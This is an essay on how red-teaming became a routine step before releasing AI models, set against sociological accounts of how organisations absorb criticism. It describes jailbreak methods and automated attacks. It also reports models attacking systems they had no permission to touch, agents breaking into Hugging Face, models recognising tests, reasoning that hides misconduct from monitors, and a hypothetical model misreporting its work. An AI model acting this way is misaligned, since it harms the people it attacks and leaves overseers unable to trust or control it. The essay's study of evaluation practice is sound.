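# The institutionalisation of red-teaming and adversarial evaluation in AI development

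## What red-teaming is and how it became a step before release

Red-teaming means taking the standpoint of an opponent or critic and trying to make a system, plan or organisation fail in order to find its faults. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a model, the program that underlies a product such as ChatGPT. Testers try to make it produce harmful output or act against its instructions. The largest developers now red-team their major models before release and publish some of their findings.

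The term comes from military war games, where a red team played the enemy. Computer security then adopted it for teams that try to break into a network much as a real attacker would. In December 2024, the Georgetown University research centre CSET gathered testers from universities, government and industry and found that the term had become less precise when applied to AI (CSET, 2025). Most participants agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some practitioners dispute even that, and nobody could point to settled best practices. Official definitions also differ. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes a US executive order of October 2023 that defined the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's weak points, usually carried out by dedicated teams using adversarial methods.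 *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (OpenAI, 2024) defines it more loosely, as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way. That definition would include a careful survey of what a model can do, even if nobody tried to break the model.

Adversarial evaluation is the broader term for tests that look for a model's dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. It includes both red-teaming and fixed sets of questions that a developer runs against every new model.

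### Activities that share the name

In expert probing, a developer gives experts access to a model and asks them to look for problems, often with few instructions. Ahmad and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. Testers of the image generator DALL·E 2 got around its block on sexual content with "visual synonyms", requests for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Testers of GPT-4o's voice functions noticed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, which a prepared list of questions would probably not have caught.

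Automated attack generation uses one model to attack another. In the method OpenAI described in 2024, one model generates goals, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and a second model learns by trial and error to trick the target model into meeting them. The second model gets a reward when an attack works and a further reward when the attack differs from earlier ones, because automated attackers otherwise tend to repeat known tricks or produce new ones that fail.

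Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do on its own or for someone with bad intentions. One has 322 questions about laboratory problems in virology. Human virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A high score is the unwelcome result, and nobody plays the adversary during the test. CSET found the line between this kind of measurement and red-teaming particularly unclear because people use the two terms interchangeably.

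Tests of safeguards try to get past the defences around those abilities, usually with prompts called jailbreaks. These defences are the refusals that a developer has trained into the model and the separate filters that scan its conversations. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the defences, but testers learn little from it about how dangerous the model would be without them.

Finally, public events let volunteers attack models for points or prizes. They attract people a company would not think to hire, but each event is short, and participants seldom know much about the system they are attacking.

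A company can truthfully claim to have red-teamed a model after doing any one of these things, so the claim alone conveys little. CSET adds that none of them can prove a model has no weaknesses, only that a weakness exists. Yet people often take a company's statement that it will red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe.

### From DALL·E 2 to safety frameworks

OpenAI dates its external red-teaming from DALL·E 2 in 2022, though it had made preliminary risk assessments for two earlier systems, GPT-3 and Codex. When red-teaming GPT-4, released in March 2023, it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that the model would act autonomously or seek power. Later that year OpenAI advertised for outside experts to join a standing network, which gave it a regular supply of testers for what had been an occasional exercise.

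In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven leading AI companies. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) notes that red-teaming was the first accountability measure on the list. In August the DEF CON security convention in Las Vegas hosted a public contest. Over two and a half days, students, community advocates, security professionals and others tried to make models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclose credit card numbers or make biased statements, and judges scored their prompts. At the closing session people were still debating whether to call the exercise red-teaming. Singh and colleagues thought the contest had succeeded in involving the public, but left open whether the data would help hold anyone to account.

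President Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. It directed developers of high-risk models to disclose their red-teaming results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidelines. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) welcomed the attention to red-teaming but warned that the practice could become "a mere rubber stamp for industry's products". It argued that a company is in effect certifying its own product if it chooses the targets, picks the testers and decides what counts as a successful attack.

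President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. By then, company policies also supported the practice. From 2023 onwards, the leading developers had published safety frameworks, which set out which test results call for which safeguards or restrictions, and who decides. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Developers also came to publish system cards with their models, describing the tests and their results. The revocation ended a federal duty to disclose but left these company rules in place. Companies can rewrite their own rules, so the rules are weaker than a statute, at least on paper.

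### A release in 2026, step by step

Two releases in early September 2026 show the current routine. One was Astra. The other was a pair of Anthropic products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. The steps in the routine overlap in practice, and their details differ between the companies.

During training, a developer saves versions of the model from different stages, called checkpoints. Testers need to know which version they have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) mentions a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. Ahmad and colleagues note that an early checkpoint shows the raw risks while there is still time to respond, but the results may be obsolete once the developer has improved the model or added protections.

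The next step is internal use, where OpenAI recently added a release gate, which stops a model from proceeding until staff have run specified tests and someone has approved the results. In July 2026, during a hacking test, agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. Versions of Astra must now pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to what people intend and permit, before OpenAI employees can use them widely as coding agents.

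Internal testing before release covers abilities, behaviour and safeguards. To test Astra's abilities, OpenAI's security experts had it try to break into a widely used web browser, supervising it without giving it ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the normal protections, and after 12 more hours it had one on the official release. To test behaviour, OpenAI took very hard hacking tasks and placed beside each a decoy system that the model had no permission to attack. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed old jailbreaks, varied them, and ran automated searches for new ones, using attackers that could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. One measured part of that search used an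 estimated 200,000 hours of processor time. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack software, and OpenAI added countermeasures.

This cycle of testing, repairing and retesting is typical. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes such a cycle in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Third-party evaluators, whom the developer does not employ, test the model next or at the same time. They are called third-party regardless of who pays them, grants them access or approves what they publish. Astra went to the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body), Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and four private red-teaming firms. The four firms reported no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The UK institute, however, put Astra into simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have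 internet access by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs the model attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

Apollo looked for deception and found little, but did not treat that result as reassuring. It had three days for testing, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra showed evaluation awareness in 50.6% of samples, meaning that its written reasoning showed it recognised a test. Such awareness can change how a model behaves. NPR reports that SecureBio received four business days, although several evaluators have adopted a standard under which 20 or more are often considered necessary. Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself and says that outside testers' input contributes to its launch decisions. In September it announced the first embedded evaluators, outsiders who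 work inside a developer over time with access to internal models, records and staff.

After testing, the developer reviews the results and makes a decision. At OpenAI, staff write an internal report on the safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The people involved at this stage run no tests themselves but read the testers' reports or a summary of them. They concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the framework's term for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by delaying parts of the model's development and release by several weeks, adding safeguards, and restricting access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Another unwelcome finding had less effect on the launch. Astra's written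 reasoning revealed its misconduct less often than that of earlier models, which made monitors that rely on this reasoning less dependable. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model, citing Astra's better record in keeping to restrictions.

OpenAI published the system card with the model on 3 September. Six days later it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of the alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

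Adversarial testing takes place before internal use, before release and after release. Red-teamers continue to attack Astra once it is released. According to OpenAI, US government testers did the same with an earlier OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent. Automated monitors also check Astra's reasoning and actions while it uses tools for customers. They can pause or end many of these sessions, although OpenAI concedes that harm may occur first.

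### When a finding has force

Red-teaming could go on without changing anything. Critical force is a test's power to change a decision, and it depends on four conditions. Suppose a company is about to release a model that will explain how to disable a hospital's drug pumps if the user spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages. Even if testers discover this flaw, there are four points at which their finding can fail to affect the release.

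1. Someone has to make the finding. The testers have three days and try only single messages, so they never see the problem.
2. Someone has to state it. A tester does see it, but the reporting form asks only for the share of harmful requests that the model refused, and she enters 99%.
3. Someone able to act has to hear it. The tester writes a plain memo, which goes to the team that maintains the test suite. The vice-president who approves the release gets a one-page summary without it.
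4. That person has to act on it. The vice-president reads the memo, learns that a repair would take a month, and releases the model unchanged on the planned date.

Because a finding must pass all four points, moderate losses at each point compound. If each point independently let through 80% of findings, only about 41% would pass all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% figure is invented, but it shows how a company with competent testers and well-meaning managers might still respond to fewer than half of the problems its testers find.

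Applying the definition takes some care. A single release that goes ahead despite a finding proves little, because a manager may have heard the finding and reasonably accepted the risk. A long run of serious findings that never changed a decision would be much harder to excuse. A clean result is also ambiguous, since it can come from a sound model or a weak test. Outsiders mostly learn of findings through documents the developer writes, so findings that failed at the first three points tend to leave no public record.

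There are three main views on how becoming routine has affected red-teaming's power to challenge AI companies. One is that companies have absorbed it, so that the tests continue but mainly provide reassurance, much as Fazelpour and colleagues feared. Others think routine makes testing strong, because a company that tests every model keeps skilled staff, tools and a stock of old attacks, and has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. Still others think the tester's position matters most, and that people will press unwelcome findings only if they have some standing outside the firm. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators, wants the law to require third-party evaluations. The disagreement depends on five questions. Who inside a firm can act on a finding? Do findings change what firms release?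 Does criticism from someone assigned to be the critic work as well as criticism from someone who believes it? Does depending on a developer for access and money make outside evaluators less critical? And do legal duties make testing more rigorous, or make it a paperwork exercise?

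## How organisations absorb criticism: five sociological accounts

The worry that a company can absorb its critics and carry on as before is much older than AI. Sociologists have described at least five ways this can happen, based on studies of a dam-building agency, American schools, British auditing, French employers and a space shuttle launch. The accounts differ over when criticism loses its effect. In some, nobody makes the damaging finding, or nobody records it in a form that could harm the organisation. In others, managers hear the criticism and even act on it, but it loses its effect later. None of the five implies that absorbed criticism is always ineffective, and in several of the original cases the organisation gave up something it would have preferred to keep.

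### Co-optation

In 1933 the US Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming across parts of seven southern states. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, and called this the grass-roots approach. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) he concluded that the approach had also protected the agency, because it brought in local farming interests that could otherwise have fought it.

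Selznick called the process co-optation, which he defined as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). Leaders do this because they cannot rule by command alone and must win consent through concessions and commitments. Betz explains that Selznick believed people, including these newcomers, take part in organisations as whole persons, with loyalties and aims beyond their formal roles. When they meet recurring problems that the official rules do not cover, they work out their own arrangements, which can change what the organisation does.

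How much co-optation changes an organisation depends on what the newcomers receive. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders visible posts, such as committee seats, to look legitimate or to get help reaching the public. The outsiders share responsibility for decisions without gaining much say in them. The TVA's county farmers' associations were largely of this kind. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence to people strong enough to hurt it. It usually keeps this quiet, because admitting it would make its officials look captured.

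The TVA yielded in this way to the region's land-grant colleges, the state universities that taught and advised farmers. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mostly served better-off farmers. The agency contracted much of its agricultural work to the colleges, and a former president of the University of Tennessee sat on its three-member board. In return, the colleges and their allies defended the agency, which helped protect its electricity programme. But the agricultural staff opposed public ownership of a broad strip of land around the new reservoirs, and the agency abandoned that policy. It also sided against other federal agencies trying to help poorer farmers.

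So co-optation did change the TVA, though in the direction its potential opponents wanted. *New Organizational Leadership*, which applies the idea to governments and international bodies that enlist charities and private standard-setters, credits Selznick with showing that co-optation can shift leadership from one organisation to another. Either form could occur at an AI company. If the company puts three well-known critics on an advisory council but gives them no access to test results, it has co-opted them formally. If only one outside laboratory has the skill to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and the laboratory could embarrass the company by withdrawing, it may have considerable influence despite having no place on the organisation chart.

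Betz reports that many critics accused Selznick of reifying organisations, or treating them as creatures with needs and characters of their own. A statement like "The TVA needed security" can hide which people wanted what. Betz thought reification was a real problem only when it stopped a researcher from asking clear questions. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the agency's early years, offers an explanation that involves more conflict and stresses New Deal quarrels, policy networks and "ruthless domination". Alvin Gouldner complained in 1955 that Selznick had studied the pressures that defeat democratic hopes but neglected those that help to fulfil them. These objections also apply to AI, where "the company absorbed its critics" may conceal a dispute between a safety team and a product team that either could have won.

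### Ceremony and decoupling

The TVA had particular opponents to placate, but many organisations set up departments and procedures that nobody in particular has demanded. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt these structures because people expect a proper organisation to have them. The usual explanation was that the structures help managers to coordinate work. Yet they kept spreading even though researchers repeatedly found that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

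Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths, meaning beliefs that people take for granted regardless of how well the structure works. In one of their examples, a company may commission econometric analyses that no one reads, understands or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can cite them as proof of prudence. No-smoking signs protect a firm from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them. Powerful organisations also try to write the expectations themselves, as when car makers try to influence the legal standards for an adequate car. Lauren Edelman later made the related argument that firms shape the meaning of law.

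The structure an organisation is expected to have can get in the way of its work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different audiences expect incompatible things. The organisation could ignore the expectations, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that its structure does not suit its work, or promise reform, but each of these would lose it support or legitimacy. It is easier to decouple the two, keeping the structure on display while the work goes on separately. Managers delegate to professionals without checking their work closely, goals become vague, and data about results disappear. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

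This arrangement depends on good faith. Staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, outsiders assume that the procedures mean something, and people tactfully overlook what does not fit. A close inspection would break with that courtesy and might reveal something damaging. Meyer and Rowan therefore predicted that such organisations would minimise inspection and make any that remained ceremonial. They added that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often prefer not to inspect either. They also observed that the US federal government mostly evaluated social programmes over which it had incomplete control, and usually did not evaluate those it ran itself.

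Red-teaming is an odd case for this theory because it is a kind of inspection that is now expected of a respectable AI company. If the theory holds, companies will keep red-teaming visible but weaken it. They will announce how many hours a red team spent on a model, and the announcement will make the company look respectable whether or not the team found anything or anyone read the report. In terms of the four conditions for critical force, either the team never makes the finding or the finding never reaches a person who can act on it.

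Meyer and Rowan expected ceremony mainly where outsiders cannot judge the product. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but that legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. Any programmer can check whether a language model writes working code, but few customers can check whether it would withstand a patient attacker, so the theory should apply better to claims about safety than to claims about ability.

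Meyer and Rowan did not regard ceremony as fraud. People who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether loosely connected organisations serve society worse overall. They did not report a study of their own in the article. They drew many of their examples from schools and ended by proposing comparisons and experiments, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections.

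In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers deliberately took advantage of knowing more than outsiders did. Others faced contradictory demands, could not agree on what those demands meant, and muddled through. A gap between what an AI company promises and what its staff do is therefore poor evidence of bad faith.

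Organisations can also start enforcing a rule that had been ceremonial. In *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett described an American elementary school where teachers had long had great freedom in their classrooms, despite a general enthusiasm for accountability. When a new principal began to enforce accountability, the teachers resisted and the school fell into turmoil. An unused clause in a safety framework could follow a similar course if a new executive, a court or an angry board decided to take it literally.

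By the 2010s organisations faced much more pressure to prove that they did what they had promised. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reconsidered decoupling in that light and distinguished two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, people do not do what the policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, they do it faithfully, but it contributes little to the policy's purpose. A developer that promises to red-team every model and skips one is an example of the first kind. A developer that spends two weeks attacking every model and files a truthful report, but uses tricks that criminals gave up a year ago, is an example of the second.

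An outsider with the company's records can discover that a test was skipped, but a pointless test is much harder to recognise. Doing so requires independent evidence about whether the test achieves its purpose, such as whether released models later fall to attacks that the red team never tried. The distinction is therefore difficult to apply to the activities Meyer and Rowan's theory was about, because their results are hard to measure and nobody can establish means–ends decoupling without measuring results. In AI safety, the worst harms are rare or have yet to happen, so an accusation of means–ends decoupling may be plausible for years before anyone can prove it.

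### Auditing and comfort

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, had already studied how checking can spread without much evidence that it works. His book *The Audit Society* (1999; first published 1997) dealt mainly with Britain. According to an LSE account of his research, governments there had moved from running services directly to relying on regulators and on organisations to control themselves. Auditing, which had begun as a check on company accounts, spread to hospitals, schools, universities and charities.

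An auditor who arrives at a hospital cannot watch every operation, and might not be able to tell a good one from a bad one. The auditor instead examines the hospital's own system of control, checking whether it sets targets, keeps records and has somebody sign them. Because the hospital expects these checks, it builds the system the auditor needs, and its staff begin to describe their work in ways that leave a record. The auditor then reports that the system is in order. Readers find the report reassuring, although they have learned little about the operations.

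Failures do not necessarily weaken the practice of auditing. Much of the public believes that a financial audit should detect fraud, whereas auditors claim only to give an opinion on the accounts. When a company collapses after a clean audit, people tend to blame the particular auditor or rules and call for better auditing. Few ask whether auditing can do what they want it to do. CSET noticed a similar gap between what people expect of red-teaming and what it can establish.

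Power saw two ways auditing affects organisations. In one, a special office deals with the auditors while everyone else works undisturbed, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect. In the other, which he called colonisation, the values of the audit spread into the work. The anthropologists Shore and Wright (2026), in *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture*, recall something like colonisation from British universities. The measurement of efficiency savings and productivity drew them away from the teaching, research and pastoral care they considered important as professionals.

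Colonisation is perhaps the more serious danger for a red team, because it can happen to skilled and honest testers. A finding such as "The model refused 99% of 5,000 harmful requests" is easy to file, compare with last year's figure and defend in a meeting. It is harder to do any of this with "The model seemed to be steering me towards an answer it had already chosen", though that might be the more important discovery. Testers who know which kinds of finding survive a review will gradually look for those. Much is lost when someone has to state a finding, and some is lost earlier because people stop looking for what they cannot report.

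Critics have objected that Power grouped too many different activities under the word "audit", and that he showed more convincingly that people rearranged their work for auditors than that the work got worse. Power has since changed his emphasis. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) offers a model of why auditing persists, centred on the audit trail, the record that lets someone reconstruct who did what. People who produce such records learn to think in terms of them, and so go on producing them. Power adds that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may enhance them. In 2022 he published a retrospective essay, *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, as a "personal and self-critical account" of how the thesis arose.

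A written record can help a critic. If a tester records a warning under her name and a manager has to sign it, the manager cannot later claim that nobody raised the problem. The signed form might reassure the board in ordinary times, but after an accident it might also be evidence that the organisation had been warned.

### Tests and displacement

Power's auditors rarely challenged the people they checked, but the critics studied by the French scholars Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello did, and for a time they were winning. *The New Spirit of Capitalism* (Boltanski and Chiapello, 2002), a paper with the same title as their 1999 book, contrasted two periods in France. Between 1968 and 1978, social movements were aggressive, unions were very active and wage-earners gained a larger share of what firms produced. By the period from 1985 to 1995, the movements had almost vanished, the unions were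 disoriented, jobs had become less secure and incomes more unequal. Boltanski and Chiapello wanted to know how so much could change with so little resistance.

Boltanski and Chiapello argue that profit alone does not persuade people to devote their working lives to a firm, so employers must also offer reasons that appeal to fairness, security or excitement, and many of those reasons come from critics of capitalism. They compared management books of the 1960s with those of the 1990s. The later books praised autonomy, creativity and loose networks of people working on projects, which were much the same things protesters had demanded in 1968.

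Boltanski and Chiapello's theory centres on the test, by which they mean any occasion that ranks people or things by some standard, such as a job interview, a school examination or a pay negotiation. People accept the ranking as fair only if the test measures what it claims to measure. Critics can object to a test in two ways. Corrective criticism accepts the standard but objects to how the test applies it, for example because the interviewer favoured his nephew. Radical criticism rejects the standard itself, for example because a person's income should not depend on impressing an employer. An organisation can answer corrective critics by tightening the test. This does not address the radical critics' objection and may hurt their cause, since a fairer interview is harder to denounce.

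Arguments about red-teaming divide in the same way. A request for longer access and more skilled attackers is a corrective criticism, and a company can grant it. Asking whether the company should build such a model at all, or why the company should decide what counts as harm, is a radical criticism that more testing cannot answer. Some critics who apply ideas like these to AI have the radical criticism in mind when they call red-teaming a distraction.

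When a test is tightened, the people who did well under the loose version also lose some of their advantages, and some of them look for new ones where no recognised test applies. Boltanski and Chiapello call this displacement, and it can happen without anyone planning it. French employers first responded to the unrest of 1968 with concessions on pay and security, and that year's settlement raised the minimum wage by about a third. From the mid-1970s they increasingly reorganised the work itself, using subcontracting, flexible contracts, teams and flatter management. Many of the old protections remained, but more people now worked in jobs they didn't cover. Unions had organised around the large factory and its fixed job categories, and they took years to articulate what was unfair about the new arrangements.

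Budgen explains in *A 'New Spirit of Capitalism' (Review)* that these changes partly answered what Boltanski and Chiapello call the artistic critique, the complaint that capitalist work is stifling and inauthentic. Firms met its demands "in ways compatible with accumulation" and so neutralised a challenge that had spread even to younger managers. Many employees did gain more control over their working day, but quite a few lost job security in exchange. Job security mattered more to other critics, who objected to poverty and exploitation.

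Of these mechanisms, only displacement can operate when a finding has passed all four points. Testers find a fault, managers hear of it and repair it, and the release gate works as intended. The risk then grows somewhere the gate does not cover. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test rather than after a release. Testing can extend to such activity, but OpenAI did not add its gate for internal use until after the break-in.

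It is hard to say how much criticism contributed to the changes in France. Budgen notes that Boltanski and Chiapello also attributed the reorganisation of work to falling profits and a crisis of authority. Firms facing those pressures might have done much the same without any protesters. And management books show what consultants recommended, which may differ from what firms did. Fath and Ehrwein (2007), in *Legitimationsprozesse wirtschaftlichen Handelns*, nevertheless treat Boltanski and Chiapello's book as a general model of how norms change, in which critique plays a major role. Anyone who uses it that way needs to apply the idea of displacement strictly, counting an activity as displaced only if it moved because the test had become stricter. Otherwise, almost any new activity can look like an escape to someone who expects one.

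### The normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its two rubber seals, a main one and a backup, had stiffened in the cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against the launch the night before. After years of work on the documents and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan reported in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers at NASA, the US space agency, had largely followed safety rules. She had expected to find, as many people had concluded, that the managers broke those rules to keep to their schedule.

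She argues that engineers had come to interpret the evidence differently over several years. The designers had expected no damage to the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They treated this as a sign of danger, investigated it, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and came back. When erosion recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original expectation of no damage. They repeated this sequence of warning, investigation, acceptance and launch. Each step was small and rested on honest engineering. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, where deviance means a departure from what the design allowed.

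NASA had a routine that somewhat resembled red-teaming. Before each flight, engineers had to defend their assessments to a series of review panels whose members looked for flaws in them. NASA took these reviews seriously, along with the rules for the countdown. On the day before the disaster, it called off an attempt to launch Challenger, first because of a stuck bolt on the hatch handle and then because of high winds. But the panels depended on the booster engineers' analysis, which looked stronger after each review it survived. Information also lost detail as it passed up the hierarchy. Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way the ordinary division of an organisation into departments and levels kept senior people from seeing the doubts, even though no one hid them.

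On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), the temperature at the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers pressed them for data. The engineers were very worried, but their data didn't clearly support them because O-rings had been damaged in warm weather too. Their case looked weak by long-standing standards, and Thiokol's managers conferred in private and withdrew the recommendation. Evidently, people can hear a finding and still not act on it because they have learned to regard such findings as ordinary.

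Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents, thought Vaughan had used culture to explain what was better explained by power. In his view, the main cause was that managers under pressure had overruled engineers who knew better. Some evidence supports him. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned his superiors in July 1985 that a failure of the joint could cost lives, so at least one person close to the problem had not come to see it as normal. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If perceptions had drifted, NASA needed outsiders who had never accepted the first eroded ring. Those outsiders would also have needed the authority to stop the launch if the problem was simply that managers could overrule anyone who objected.

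An AI developer is exposed to both problems. Suppose a model misreports its own work in 2% of tests. Reviewers are alarmed, and after a long debate the company releases the model with extra monitoring. Nothing terrible happens. The next model misreports its work in 3% of tests, and the company's report describes it as comparable to its predecessor. The company now covers in one sentence a kind of result it once debated at length, even though the tests have improved, the staff are conscientious and every document is accurate.

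### Predictions about red-teaming

When a company releases a model despite an unwelcome test result, almost any of these accounts could explain the decision, and more than one may be true of the same company. Only the history around such decisions can distinguish the accounts: how much influence the critics had, what the testers recorded, where the riskiest work was happening and what the company had accepted the time before. The table lists ceremony and means–ends decoupling separately because they lead to different predictions about whether staff carry out the tests.

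| Account | What it predicts about red-teaming | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Critics who take advisory posts share the blame for releases and change few of them. Critics who hold something the company needs, such as rare expertise, do change its rules. | Advisers with no independent leverage repeatedly delay or alter releases, or critics with strong leverage gain nothing. |
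| Ceremony (policy–practice decoupling) | Companies publicise the fact of testing more than its results. Staff can shorten or skip a required test without consequence, and outsiders seldom ask. | Companies invite hard inspection, publish damaging results in detail and hold back a model when a required test is missing. |
| Means–ends decoupling | Staff complete every required test, but the results do not predict which models cause trouble in use. | Models that do worse in testing have more incidents after release, and repairs that follow from testing reduce them. |
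| Auditing and comfort | Testers move towards attacks that they can count and compare, and open-ended probing shrinks. After a failure, companies add more documentation of the same kind. | Findings without a number attached keep reaching decision-makers and changing decisions. After a failure, companies drop or redesign the tests that missed it. |
| Tests and displacement | Companies grant requests for better tests and resist challenges to the standard itself. When a test becomes stricter, risky activity grows where the test does not apply. | Activity stays where it was after the test becomes stricter, tests reach new activities before harm occurs, or a company gives up a kind of system because critics reject it outright. |
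| Normalisation of deviance | A result that once caused alarm becomes the baseline for the next model, and the accepted level rises without new evidence that it is safe. | Companies keep to a limit they wrote down in advance even after several releases without an accident, or make it stricter. |

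## The view that AI red-teaming has been absorbed

Those who think AI companies have absorbed red-teaming rarely deny that testers find real faults. One of their complaints is that red-teaming reassures the public, customers and governments while leaving companies free to release what they like. Another is that it has narrowed people's idea of a fault, so that testers work hard to get a bad answer out of a finished model while nobody questions the plan to build it. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a company might hold back every model that fails a trivial test, or run thorough tests and ignore the results.

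Some of these critics make claims about motive and others about effect, and the two need different evidence. Showing that a company runs tests mainly to look responsible requires evidence of what its managers intended. Tests could reassure outsiders and leave decisions unchanged even if every manager sincerely believed in them, so showing this requires evidence about the outsiders and the decisions. Words like "theatre" and "ritual" suggest a motive, but most of the published evidence is about effect.

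### Reassurance without constraint

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether AI red-teaming was security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They examined six exercises that had left some public record, which involved Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at the DEF CON contest. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the comments on red-teaming that companies, academics and others had sent to the US standards agency.

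All six exercises turned up harmful or risky behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies instead proposed or made repairs, but often described them so vaguely that Feffer and colleagues could not tell whether the problem had gone away. Organisers published specific examples of bad behaviour in only three of the six cases, and a full set of attacks (38,961) in only one. Most of the flaws that outside researchers reported also persisted. In one exception, a team found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI made the attack harder and forbade it in the terms of use, but only after the team published its paper, 90 days after telling the company.

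Feffer and colleagues warned that red-teaming could turn into "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites its tests as assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They also suspected that conflicts of interest may keep in-house teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while the outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block it.

There are only six of these cases, and they are now old. Feffer and colleagues took them from public reports, so they may not be typical. The DEF CON contest was a public event that wasn't tied to a particular release, so it could not have stopped one. In the other five, managers may have had good reason to accept the risk. The sample included no case like OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra in 2026.

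Feffer and colleagues also conceded that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, and they found that in every case it had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. They directed their charge of theatre at people who present red-teaming as an answer to every risk.

The same worry came up in August 2025, when OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new faults in two of its models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone could download these models and change them. Weedon (2025) pointed out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI had thereby given up the ability to enforce safeguards or withdraw access if harm followed. OpenAI therefore could not use contestants' discoveries to fix copies already in circulation. At best, the discoveries would improve later models, and OpenAI said that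 each new issue could become a reusable test.

Weedon, who had led red-teaming at the games company Niantic, asked OpenAI to publish more about what it did with the findings, including which risks it chose to fix, why, and whether the findings led to real changes or only to documents. Without this information, she thought, outsiders could not tell safety work from "accountability theater". She raised this concern as a question and called the contest meaningful progress. She wrote while the contest was still running, so her article is evidence about its design, not its results.

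*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the reassurance that red-teaming offers, but also gives a reason to think companies want more from it. The four researchers work at Microsoft, though they say their essay uses no internal information and does not rest on a particular study. They note that developers advertise red-teaming as proof of responsibility. OpenAI, for instance, featured it prominently on the launch page for its video generator, Sora. But business customers also want chatbots that behave consistently and do not invent facts, and the first company to supply them might capture the market, so companies have a commercial reason to find faults, whatever they think of regulators.

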